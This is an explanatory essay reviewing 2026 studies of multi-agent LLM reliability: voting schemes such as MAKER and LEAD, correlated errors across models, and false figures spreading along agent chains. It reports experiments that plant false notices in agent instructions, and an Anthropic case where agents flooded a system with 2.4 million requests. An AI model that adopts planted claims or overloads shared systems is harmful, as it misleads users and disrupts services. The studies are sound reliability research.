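For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3. At each step, the first agent chose its words with no randomness, and the others with a small amount. The system made every move correctly. It would also have done so under a simpler rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

One complete success is weak evidence for a success rate near 99%, since a system with a 50% success rate could easily succeed once too. The voting record is better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the theory predicts.

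The formula assumes that the votes are independent. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. There was no step that it got wrong both times, and they took this as a sign that the errors were independent enough.

But the test could detect only strong correlation. At an error rate of 0.22%, each run of 10,000 steps contains about 22 errors, and all 22 would have recurred if the model always failed at the same steps. If only 1% of its errors fell on steps that it always gets wrong, the full puzzle would contain about 23 such steps, any one of which would ruin the result. Yet four out of five samples of 10,000 steps would contain none of them (own arithmetic).

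Errors in the full run were somewhat correlated. If they had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such double errors among the unfiltered replies, especially when a lenient program repaired badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them. Discarding long and badly formatted replies removed some of the double errors but barely changed the average error rate, because so few replies were too long. This red-flagging therefore helped mainly by reducing correlation.

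Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. Because an answer needed a lead of three votes to win, at least eight of the 18 votes must have been wrong. At an error rate of 0.22%, that would practically never happen, even in a million steps (own arithmetic). In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the agents read one peg upside down and took its bottom disk, number 14, for the top one. They all decided to move disk 13 onto that peg, but one reply put it at the bottom of the pile and another put it at the top. Because the program compares answers exactly, it counted these as two different answers, which split the wrong votes.

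Both wrong positions also broke the rules, since each had a larger disk on top of a smaller one. A program that checked for legal positions would have rejected them. MAKER had no such check, so only the vote could correct the error.

A few steps like this one can matter more than the average. If votes at a single step are right only 60% of the time, a three-vote lead picks the right answer 77% of the time, so the whole puzzle can't be solved more often than that. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail. They suggest rewording the question for each agent, so that a particular phrase or layout doesn't mislead all of them.

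### A puzzle where the vote fails

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach, without red-flagging, on a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces on a row of squares must change places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, which is 143 for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, each call to the model produced one move, and the first answer to lead by three votes won.

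OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle with n = 11 in 14% of runs without voting and in 76% with it. With voting, it solved only 16% of runs at n = 12 and none at n = 13. The method had worked for a million moves in another puzzle but failed within 200 in this one.

A success rate of 14% over 143 moves corresponds to an average of about 98.6% per move. If every move had that success rate, the formula would predict that a lead of three votes solves the puzzle more than 99.9% of the time (own arithmetic). The actual result was very different because the errors were concentrated on a few moves. o4-mini was almost always right at most positions, but from n = 12 upwards it was wrong more than half the time at some of them. At those positions, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at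 every step, for up to 12 disks.

An agent that sees only the current position also cannot notice an earlier mistake. Pushkin and Abbé therefore let agents look further ahead. Their system, LEAD, first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, agents write out eight moves, starting from the current position or the one before it. The system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. Writing out eight moves made o4-mini slightly less accurate at easy positions but more accurate at the hardest ones, perhaps because a bad move causes visible problems a few moves later.

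With LEAD, o4-mini solved 100% of the puzzles at n = 11, 56% at n = 12 and 76% at n = 13, with 50 runs for each n. This suggests that the smallest possible steps aren't always best. A short context protects an agent from the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, but a very short one can remove the information the agent needs to correct itself. LEAD still accepts a wrong move if every agent agrees on it at first, so it works only where a difficult step causes some disagreement.

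Different models mostly had trouble with different positions, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that a mix of models might get past steps where copies of one model fail.

### Objections to the puzzle

The most common objection to MAKER is that the prompt told its agents how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues did this deliberately, because they wanted to test only execution (carrying out a plan) and not insight (finding one). Cognizant also describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names planning and generating ideas as the next step. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it limits the result to tasks for which someone already has a reliable plan.

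A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle, with no errors and at almost no cost. Pushkin and Abbé cite a report that models that fail to write out all the moves can write such a program. Meyerson and colleagues excluded models with access to tools because they were studying what models can do by themselves. The puzzle is a reasonable test for that purpose, because a program can grade every move. But their result does not support Cognizant's claim of a "multi-agent advantage", a result that no single-agent model can achieve, because a single agent that can run code could easily solve the puzzle.

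In most real work, nobody supplies a list of steps in advance. Meyerson and colleagues addressed this in a preliminary experiment, testing a more general version of MAKER on multiplication problems without telling it how to break them up. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and further agents solved the smallest parts and combined the results, also by voting. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% on six-digit numbers. This shows that agents can also choose how to divide a problem by voting. But multiplication has well-known methods of division, so the experiment is weak evidence about tasks like designing a computer program. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no workable division into small steps.

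Answers are also harder to compare exactly outside such puzzles. Two correct programs or good summaries will rarely match word for word, so correct answers can split the vote. Meyerson and colleagues list inexact matches as a problem still to solve. A model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but unlike MAKER's vote counter, it can make mistakes. In the multiplication experiment, agents voted for one of several candidate answers, which avoids the need for identical answers but makes the result depend on how well the agents judge.

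### Earlier work on reliable systems from unreliable parts

John von Neumann dealt with a similar problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), based on lectures he gave in 1952. He wanted to know how a computing machine could work reliably if each of its parts failed with some probability ε. One of his answers was to run three copies of a calculation and feed their results into a "majority organ", which outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs share.

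The majority organ can fail too, with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η^2 − 2η^3). The first term is the error the organ adds, and the second is the input error that remains after the vote. If ε is below one sixth, repeated votes can keep the error rate low. At ε = 1%, it settles at about 1.03%, however long the calculation is. If ε is above one sixth, the error rate drifts towards one half and the output becomes meaningless.

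This arrangement has two drawbacks. The result can never be more reliable than the last organ, and the machine roughly triples in size with each layer of votes, because the three inputs need separate copies of everything before them. Von Neumann's second construction replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires and took the signal that the great majority carried. The chance of failure fell exponentially with the size of the bundle. MAKER avoids both drawbacks because an ordinary computer program counts each vote, practically without error, and can then pass a single position to all the agents at the next step.

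Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to AI systems in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. The goal is to combine several copies of an AI that behaves acceptably most of the time into a system that fails much less often. Voting achieves this if the copies fail randomly and independently, and if their acceptable answers agree often enough to win. Christiano treated inputs that reliably make an AI fail as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. The hard positions in Checkers Jumping are inputs of this kind, whereas the problem MAKER solved was one of random failures.

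The research organisation Ought studied whether many people or models could solve a difficult problem together if each worked only briefly and saw only a small part of it. It called this approach factored cognition. The approach requires dividing the problem into parts that each make sense by themselves. In the Towers of Hanoi, an agent needs only the strategy and the current position, which makes the puzzle an unusually easy case for factored cognition.

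*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) connects MAKER to a more recent theory, in which agents check each other's claims and errors shrink from layer to layer. It describes the match as only structural. The theory covers checks that settle a claim with logical certainty, whereas MAKER collects repeated answers to the same question and relies on chance errors to cancel out.

### The Six Sigma Agent

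In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim similar reliability for office work such as checking invoices, routing customer complaints and analysing contracts. They work at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. Their system divides a job into small actions, has five agents do each one, and groups answers with similar meanings before counting the votes. If the vote is unclear, it adds agents, up to thirteen. They report 3.4 defects per million actions, the target of the Six Sigma method in manufacturing, compared with 50,000 for a single agent with an error rate of 5%.

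These figures are calculations, not counts of observed errors. According to an appendix, they follow from the formula for a majority vote among independent agents. They are also inaccurate. Thirteen independent agents with a 5% error rate would produce about 1 defect per million, not 3.4, and nine would produce 33, not 80 (own arithmetic).

The formula also assumes that thirteen agents vote on every action, but the system that Patel and colleagues built starts with five and adds more only if no answer has at least 60% of the votes. Three votes out of five are therefore enough to end the voting. If wrong answers agree, as they assume in their worst case, the system would accept a wrong answer from the first five agents in about 1,160 of every million actions. Elsewhere they describe a 3–2 split as unclear enough to add agents. Even then, the system would accept wrong majorities of four or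 five about 30 times per million actions (own arithmetic).

The weakest assumption is that the agents' errors are independent. Patel and colleagues justify it by the random variation in each agent's answers, but they also report correlations between errors: 0.42 for copies of one model, 0.18 after they increased the randomness, and about 0.08 for models from different companies. Their formula for correlated errors assumes that the agents all fail or succeed together with probability ρ and are independent otherwise. At ρ = 0.08, the shared failures alone come to 0.08 × 5% = 0.4% of actions, or 4,000 defects per million (own arithmetic). Adding agents cannot reduce this number, because all the agents make the same mistake in a shared failure.

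Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that eleven agents could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99 and still meet the target, but this is an algebraic mistake. By their own formula, eleven agents miss the target even if their errors are fully independent, and thirteen could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005 (own arithmetic). Other patterns of correlation might do less damage than the one they assume, but finding out would require checking a very large number of real answers for errors. At 3.4 defects per million actions, a job of 20 actions would go wrong about once in 15,000 times, compared with about once in 13 at 4,000 per million.

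## Fifteen models voting on legal questions

If copies of one model share their mistakes, letting different models vote may help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fifteen models from twelve developers. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, less often than the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4%.

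Law students and the project's own legal team wrote the benchmark's 1,042 questions, and specialists reviewed them. The vote covers the 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one right answer. Every model received the same instructions and had to answer from its training, without internet access. Manrique and colleagues switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words.

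Individual models scored between 57.7% and 90.5%. All fifteen were right on 95 questions, and all were wrong on five. If they had erred independently, all fifteen would have been right on about three questions, and at least one would have been right on every question. A majority vote would then have been right about 98% of the time (own arithmetic).

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help", which is too strong. The average model scored 74.6%, almost ten points below the vote, and the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models (own arithmetic). Voting is a good option for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

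When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. The 87% is less striking if it is the share of mistaken models that chose the most common wrong option, because a question that only one model got wrong would count as 100%.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest ones referred to a document that the models didn't have, or to a court ruling more recent than their training data. The models also tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above". In one question, the reviewers had overlooked an option that mistakenly read "thirty percent (10%)".

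### Why counting votes cannot close the gap

The 98.4% is an upper limit for a perfect verifier choosing among the fifteen models' answers. It is weak evidence of what the models know, because at least one of fifteen people guessing blindly among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions (own arithmetic).

The majority was wrong on 48 questions, and on 43 of these at least one model was right. On 22 of the 43, at most three of the fifteen models were right. Suppose twelve models choose A and the same three choose B on two questions, but A is right on one question and B on the other. Any rule based only on the votes must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one wrong. If the larger group is usually right, the best such rule is to choose the larger group's answer both times.

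Manrique and colleagues assert that no unsupervised rule (one that works without an answer key) recovers the right answers, but they tested only a simple majority. On the other 21 questions, at least four models were right, and a rule that gave stronger models more weight might get some of these right. It could estimate each model's strength from how often it agrees with the others. Following Gemini alone would have given 19 more right answers than the vote, but identifying Gemini as the best model requires an answer key.

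### Three models settling bets

On a prediction market, people bet on future events, and someone has to decide afterwards whether each event happened. Kota (2026) had three models do this in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, using 1,189 yes-or-no questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, which is named as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its tables. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten web sources.

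The three models were each right 81.2 to 82.4% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time. It was right 82.93% of the time, with six more correct answers than DeepSeek gave alone. Independent errors would have made all three models wrong on about seven questions, but they were all wrong on 114, more than half of the 203 that the vote got wrong (own arithmetic).

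One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Another was whether a budget bill that cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid would become law. The models correctly read in their sources that the cuts would exceed that amount, but all three answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The Powell error came from the shared sources, and separate searches might have avoided it. In the Medicaid case, the models had adequate evidence, but all three interpreted it too cautiously.

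Kota also had the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy fell to about 76%, which Kota attributes to confidently wrong models persuading the others. The study's counts don't support this explanation. The models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two, while the group got about 80 more questions wrong than the simple vote. Most of the drop must have occurred before the models saw each other's answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of debate.

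### The effective number of voters

The formula for the effective size of a team, which Fortuna and Bertalanič used for copies of small models, follows from a short calculation. Count each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v be the variance of a vote. If the errors of any two voters have correlation r, their covariance is rv. The average of n votes combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so its variance is

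(nv + n(n − 1)rv)/n^2 = v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent votes has variance v/m. The two variances are equal if

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of voters, which approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives the example of a thousand voters with r = 0.1, who count as about ten. In Kota's study the correlation between two models averaged 0.6, so the three models counted as 1.4 voters, and any number of similar models would count as fewer than 1.7 (own arithmetic).

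However, the formula describes only how tightly the share of right votes clusters around its average. The accuracy of the vote depends on whether that share is above or below one half on each question. Two sets of yes-or-no questions can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation but very different results (own arithmetic):

- Each voter is right 93% of the time on half the questions and 67% of the time on the other half. The average is 80% and r is about 0.1. A very large majority is always right.
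- Each voter is right 84% of the time on ten questions out of eleven and 40% of the time on the eleventh. The average is again 80% and r is 0.1. A very large majority is right on only 91% of the questions.

### Where a very large vote ends up

Aksu proves that for yes-or-no questions, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions that each voter gets right less than half the time. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that with more than two options, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

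Suppose that voters are right 95% of the time on 85% of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. On average they are right 84% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, the majority does as follows (own arithmetic):

| Number of voters | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 96.7% |
| 15 | 85.1% | 99.9% |
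| Very many | 85% | practically 100% |

Three voters do slightly better than fifteen. They are already almost always right on the easy questions, and on the hard ones they are occasionally right by luck, a chance that a larger group loses. The error correlation in this example is 0.53, about the same as between the two least correlated models in Kota's study.

Fortuna and Bertalanič compared the rule with real votes. They collected up to 90 answers per question from each of their thirteen small models and used them to predict the accuracy of teams of different sizes. Across 650 combinations of model, test and team size, the predictions were off by 0.48 percentage points on average. This is not a very demanding check, because the predictions and the results came partly from the same answers. The predicted gains from voting were small. Even an unlimited number of copies would have added an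 average of only 0.4 to 1.2 points to the accuracy of a single answer, depending on which of the five tests was used.

If a model makes only occasional calculation errors, its most common answer is still the right one, so other copies can outvote the errors. Most of the errors in the million-step puzzle were of this kind. But a model that has learned a legal rule wrongly gives the wrong answer most often, so adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Adding other models doesn't help if they have learned the same wrong rule.

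Making a model's answers more random doesn't turn a misconception into an occasional slip. When Fortuna and Bertalanič increased the randomness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its copies agreed less, and more questions got a correct answer from at least one copy. The vote's accuracy stayed the same because the added variety consisted of different wrong answers.

Reasoning before answering made voting more useful. Two of the thirteen models reasoned first even though the instructions asked for the answer first. Going from one voter to thirty raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most 1 point in either direction. Errors were also less correlated between copies of these two models.

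### Which models make the same mistakes

Correlations between right and wrong answers are lower for different models than for copies of one model, but they remain substantial:

| Voters | Source | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.78 on average |
| Five models of similar size from different developers | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.54 |
| The most successful mix of five models | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.37 |
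| Three models from different developers, with the same evidence | Kota | 0.53 to 0.69 |

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested more models than either of these studies. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. When they ran the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, so a vote among three runs gained almost nothing. For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6.

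These are latent correlations, which can't be compared directly with those in the table. Li and Hai assume that each yes-or-no vote reflects a hidden score and calculate the correlation between the scores. If each model is right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 0.37 between the votes themselves. Under Li and Hai's model, a majority vote among an unlimited number of such models would be right only 86% of the time (own arithmetic).

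After adjusting for the models' capability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear tendency for models from the same developer to share more mistakes, even though such models probably share training data and methods. Kota suggests that overlapping training data may explain why DeepSeek and Llama had the most strongly correlated errors of the three pairs, but didn't test this.

Manrique and colleagues grouped their fifteen models by how often they chose the same option. The groups followed capability more closely than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence that strong models share mistakes, because they also agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Two that are each right 58% of the time agree on only about 40% if their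 errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options (own arithmetic).

Copies of a model can also make the same choice when they have far more than four options. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that computes images from simulated light) or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could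 communicate.

These examples give less reason to expect that agents' wrong answers will differ merely because many wrong answers are possible, though they don't measure error correlation, since a shared branch name is not a wrong answer. Identical choices can also cause a failure even when each would be harmless by itself. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.

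### Mixing models

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested whether different models vote more accurately together than copies of one model do. They used half of the questions to select the best team of five from their eight strongest models, then tested that team on the other half. The team scored 83.2%, 22 points above its members' average, but its strongest member, gpt-oss-20b, scored 86.8% alone. A team of five weaker models also beat its members' average but scored 2.5 points below its best member. As in the Colombian vote, each weak model's vote counted as much as the strongest model's.

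Mixing models worked better for numerical estimates. Fermi problems ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the estimates of the five weaker models, the typical error was 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five. One model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, but two different wrong options on a multiple-choice question don't combine into the right one. Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. Even after Fortuna and Bertalanič excluded questions with implausible reference answers, all ten models in this test erred in the same direction on 19% of the remaining questions.

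### Auditing the reasoning

A team can also examine the arguments behind the votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built AgentAuditor, which arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree. Shared steps form the trunk, and the tree branches where the agents disagree. At each fork, another model reads the next few steps of each branch and chooses the better-supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained this model on problems with known answers so that it wouldn't simply follow the larger group.

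On four tests of mathematics and general knowledge, AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose the right answer in 65% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 82% on AMC, a set of competition problems. A model that judged the complete solutions did so in 7% and 73% of cases. AgentAuditor also overturned 2.7% of correct majorities on GSM8K and 8.3% on AMC.

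All the agents were small models, and the stronger ones benefited less. With the strongest, AgentAuditor added only 0.4 to 0.7 points on GSM8K. It also needs a disagreement to examine. It would have found no dissenting answer on the 114 questions that all of Kota's models got wrong, and on the Medicaid question the models also gave the same reasoning.

### Changing the number of votes required

Li and Hai kept the vote but changed the number of approvals needed. Demanding four approvals out of five may be sensible if approving a faulty program does much more harm than rejecting a good one. They chose the thresholds on half of their items and measured the losses on the other half, weighting each type of error by the harm it does. Simple majorities had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing thresholds using these weights, but treating errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50.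 Replacing the assumption of independence with the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77.

Less than a fifth of the 15.7% total reduction came from the correlations, and most of it came from deciding which mistakes matter more. A higher threshold rejects more bad items but also more good ones, and it can't stop an error that every model approves. If the models' votes are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be weaker evidence of quality than approval by a smaller majority.

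### Using disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between models can help identify questions that need human review. Kota's three models were right on 88% of the questions they agreed on, but when they split, the majority was right only 58% of the time. Kota proposes that the system settle a question by itself only if all three models agree and their average stated confidence is high, and pass the rest to people. The questions that met both conditions made up 47% of the total, and the models were right on 97.87% of them. Kota set the confidence threshold at the median of the same data, so the result needs confirmation on new questions. The system would also settle twelve of these 563 questions wrongly (own arithmetic) without human review.

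## A false claim passed along a chain of agents

Each agent in a chain builds on the text of the one before it, so a mistake becomes part of the next agent's material, whereas in a vote the other agents can outvote it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a report on the aircraft maker Boeing in which the first agent puts the cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second calculates from this figure that costs rose by 8.3%. The third writes that Boeing struggled with rising costs, and the fourth approves the text because it is consistent.

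To measure how often such errors survive, Singh and Pawar built a chain of four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each agent after the researcher receives only the previous agent's text. Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions with known answers and altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

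In the main comparison, all four agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple program compared the figures in the text with reference values, either at each of the three handovers, only after the reviewer, or not at all:

| Checks | False figures that survived | Reports without a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| At every handover | 16.2% | 68.6% |

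### Why the late check failed

According to Singh and Pawar, this happens because the evidence needed to judge a claim gets lost along the chain. Anyone with the filing can see that $71.2 billion is wrong. The 8.3% appears in no filing, so a checker would have to work out which two figures it came from and repeat the calculation. A sentence about rising costs may contain no figure to check. The reviewer can't notice the error because it has no filings and the rest of the report is consistent with the false figure.

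A separate experiment measured this loss with agents based on the small model gpt-4o-mini. The larger gpt-4o, judging without reference values, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program with reference values found 91.9% at the start and 67.1% at the end. Both detection rates fell most at the first handover.

However, lost evidence explains only part of the difference between 58.4% and 16.2%. The check after the last agent could detect errors but not correct them, because no agent came after it. Its advantage of 2.3 points over no check is therefore probably chance. The checks at the handovers passed corrections to the next agent. The two arrangements therefore differed in whether a detected error could be fixed, and not only in timing, as Singh and Pawar say. Since a program could still find two thirds of the errors at the end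 of the other chain, a late check that sent reports back for correction might have done much better.

The handover checks also had the right values to compare with, which a team often lacks. Without those values, the best of five models found 87.0% of the false figures in the researcher's text and the worst found 51.4%. In 87 of the 266 cases that the handover checks caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent didn't replace it with the right one.

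### Three checks that caught the same errors

Singh and Pawar model a false claim as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The claim starts as a raw fact, becomes a calculated figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. At the three handovers, 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the false figures escaped the check. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted survival rate of 10.6%, but Singh and Pawar measured 16.2%.

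The first check missed 85 of the 346 false figures, and the other two together found only 5 of those 85 (own arithmetic). All three checks missed 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. The prediction was too low because the multiplication assumes that the later checks are just as good at finding the errors that the first one missed. Survival was lower than 23.1% only because some false figures dropped out of the text without any check.

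The results also contradict Singh and Pawar's expectation that more false claims would survive a longer unchecked chain. Without checks, the share of planted figures still present fell at every stage, from 96.8% after the researcher to 60.7% after the reviewer. The remaining figures were harder to recognise.

### When later agents can repair errors

The product rule treats every error as final. A model with two states, right and wrong, drops this assumption (the formulas and figures in this part are own arithmetic). Suppose that each agent turns correct work into wrong work with probability e and repairs wrong work that it inherits with probability c. If the work is wrong with probability q before an agent handles it, the probability afterwards is

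q(1 − c) + (1 − q)e.

The error share stops changing when agents repair errors as fast as they add new ones, that is, when qc = (1 − q)e. Solving for q gives

q = e/(e + c).

Each further agent brings the error share closer to this level. After n agents that started from correct work, it is

e/(e + c) × (1 − (1 − e − c)^n).

With e = 0.05 and c = 0.2, the error share approaches 0.05/0.25 = 20%, so reliability levels off at 80% instead of falling to zero. If c = 0, the formula reduces to the product rule, 1 − (1 − e)^n.

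The model assumes that an agent can repair an old error as easily as a new one. The financial reports suggest otherwise, since the false figures became harder to recognise as they moved along the chain. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which only the next agent can repair an error.

| Number of agents | No repair | Any later agent repairs with c = 0.2 | Only the next agent repairs, with c = 0.2 |
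|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 85% | 81% |
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 66% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 44% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% | 13% |

Reliability in the last column falls towards zero, but more slowly than without repair. It can level off in a long chain only if late agents can still recognise early errors, for example because they can see the original sources. The model also overstates the reliability of long chains because it treats the work as either right or wrong, so one repair fixes everything.

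### How often agents repair what they inherit

An agent can repeat another agent's mistake even when it has the evidence to answer correctly. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with database queries and questions about text passages. The second of two agents received all the evidence it needed, and its answers were compared with and without the first agent's message. It could answer correctly by itself in 2,667 cases, but in 297 of these (11.1%) it gave a wrong answer after reading the message. In the worst combination of model and task, the rate was 32%. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the answers that changed from right to wrong, and 77 of them matched the first agent's wrong answer.

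Their results on database queries give a rough value for c. With gpt-4o-mini in both roles, the first agent was wrong on 92 of 150 queries. The second agent got 17 of these 92 right (18.5%) when it couldn't see the wrong answer, but only 6 (6.5%) when it could. In a long chain with e = 0.05, reliability would level off at 57% with c = 0.065 and at 79% with c = 0.185 (own arithmetic). Both rates are low partly because copies of the same model often fail on the same queries.

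The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Wrong messages still did damage when the second agent answered before reading the message, when the message no longer came from a "teammate", and when the instructions gave priority to the evidence. Reasoning step by step helped some models and made others worse. In the reasoning that Gong and colleagues examined, agents usually cited the right evidence but still adopted the wrong answer.

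Removing all messages would also be a mistake. When the first agent was right, losing its message lowered the second agent's accuracy by 21 to 25 points. Removing only suspicious messages helps if enough of them are wrong. Gong and colleagues estimate that this share must be about 66% for the database queries, where most first answers were wrong, but 94% for a set of text questions where only 13% were. Even a message with a wrong conclusion can contain useful steps. On one set of questions, wrong messages from the model Kimi K2.6 helped the second agent in 22 cases, and in 86% of these the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

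The effect of an inherited error thus varies from one exchange to the next. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates this effect from the text of each exchange. The method calculates the effect on the receiver's risk of error twice, once assuming the sender was right and once assuming it was wrong, then weights the two results by the sender's own estimated risk. In teams of four small Qwen3 agents, the chance that a wrong final answer got a higher risk score than a right one was about 5 percentage points higher than with an earlier method. The method needs the receiver's answer, so it can identify work to redo but can't prevent the error.

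### False consensus

In many teams an agent hears from several others, so the same false claim can reach it more than once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, define a false consensus as the share of agents that accept a false claim staying above a set threshold for several rounds. An agent accepts a claim if it repeats it as true or relies on it. Mentioning a claim to reject it doesn't count, but automatic scoring can miss this distinction. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that blamed agents in a trip-planning team for errors they were only reporting.

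Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, every agent eventually accepted the notice, even though some of these teams included reviewers or testers.

They then fitted a model in which each neighbour that accepts the claim passes it on with probability β per round, and an agent drops the claim with probability δ. The second number corresponds to c in the two-state model, and it was almost zero everywhere:

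| Team structure | Passed on, per neighbour and round (β) | Dropped, per round (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Central agent with workers | 0.67 | 0 |
| Everyone hears everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The low β in the last row gives little protection, because an agent can adopt the claim from any of its neighbours. If four neighbours accept the claim, the agent would adopt it with probability 1 − 0.63^4, or 84%, in a single round (own arithmetic).

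In teams with a central agent, how far the claim spread depended heavily on where it started. All agents accepted it when the central agent had it first. When a worker had it first, it reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in another, because it could spread only through the central agent.

These results don't extend to every small error. Models are trained to follow their instructions, so a false notice placed in those instructions is unusually persuasive. When Xie and colleagues stated a false claim plainly in an ordinary message, it rarely reached the team's final result. The main exception was one framework on mathematical tasks, where the claim reached the final result in 47% of runs.

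Xie and colleagues also argue that a false consensus becomes harder to reverse with time. Their measure doesn't test this, because it counts the rounds the claim had affected before someone intervened, and that number grows with any delay. They also tested a safeguard that splits messages into single claims, checks them and blocks the false ones. In its strictest setting, it kept the false claim out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. A version that detected false claims but didn't block them did so in 3.1%, hardly better than the 2.2% with no safeguard. The late check in the financial chain had the same weakness.

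### Predicting the damage from each agent's reactions

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose REPA, which uses measurements of the individual agents to calculate, before the whole system runs, how much damage an error will do. They run the same task with and without a planted error and score how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. If one agent passes on 80% of a difference in its input and the next passes on half, the final output changes by 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the original difference. REPA does this for four types of error at once and adds up the effects when an agent receives several messages.

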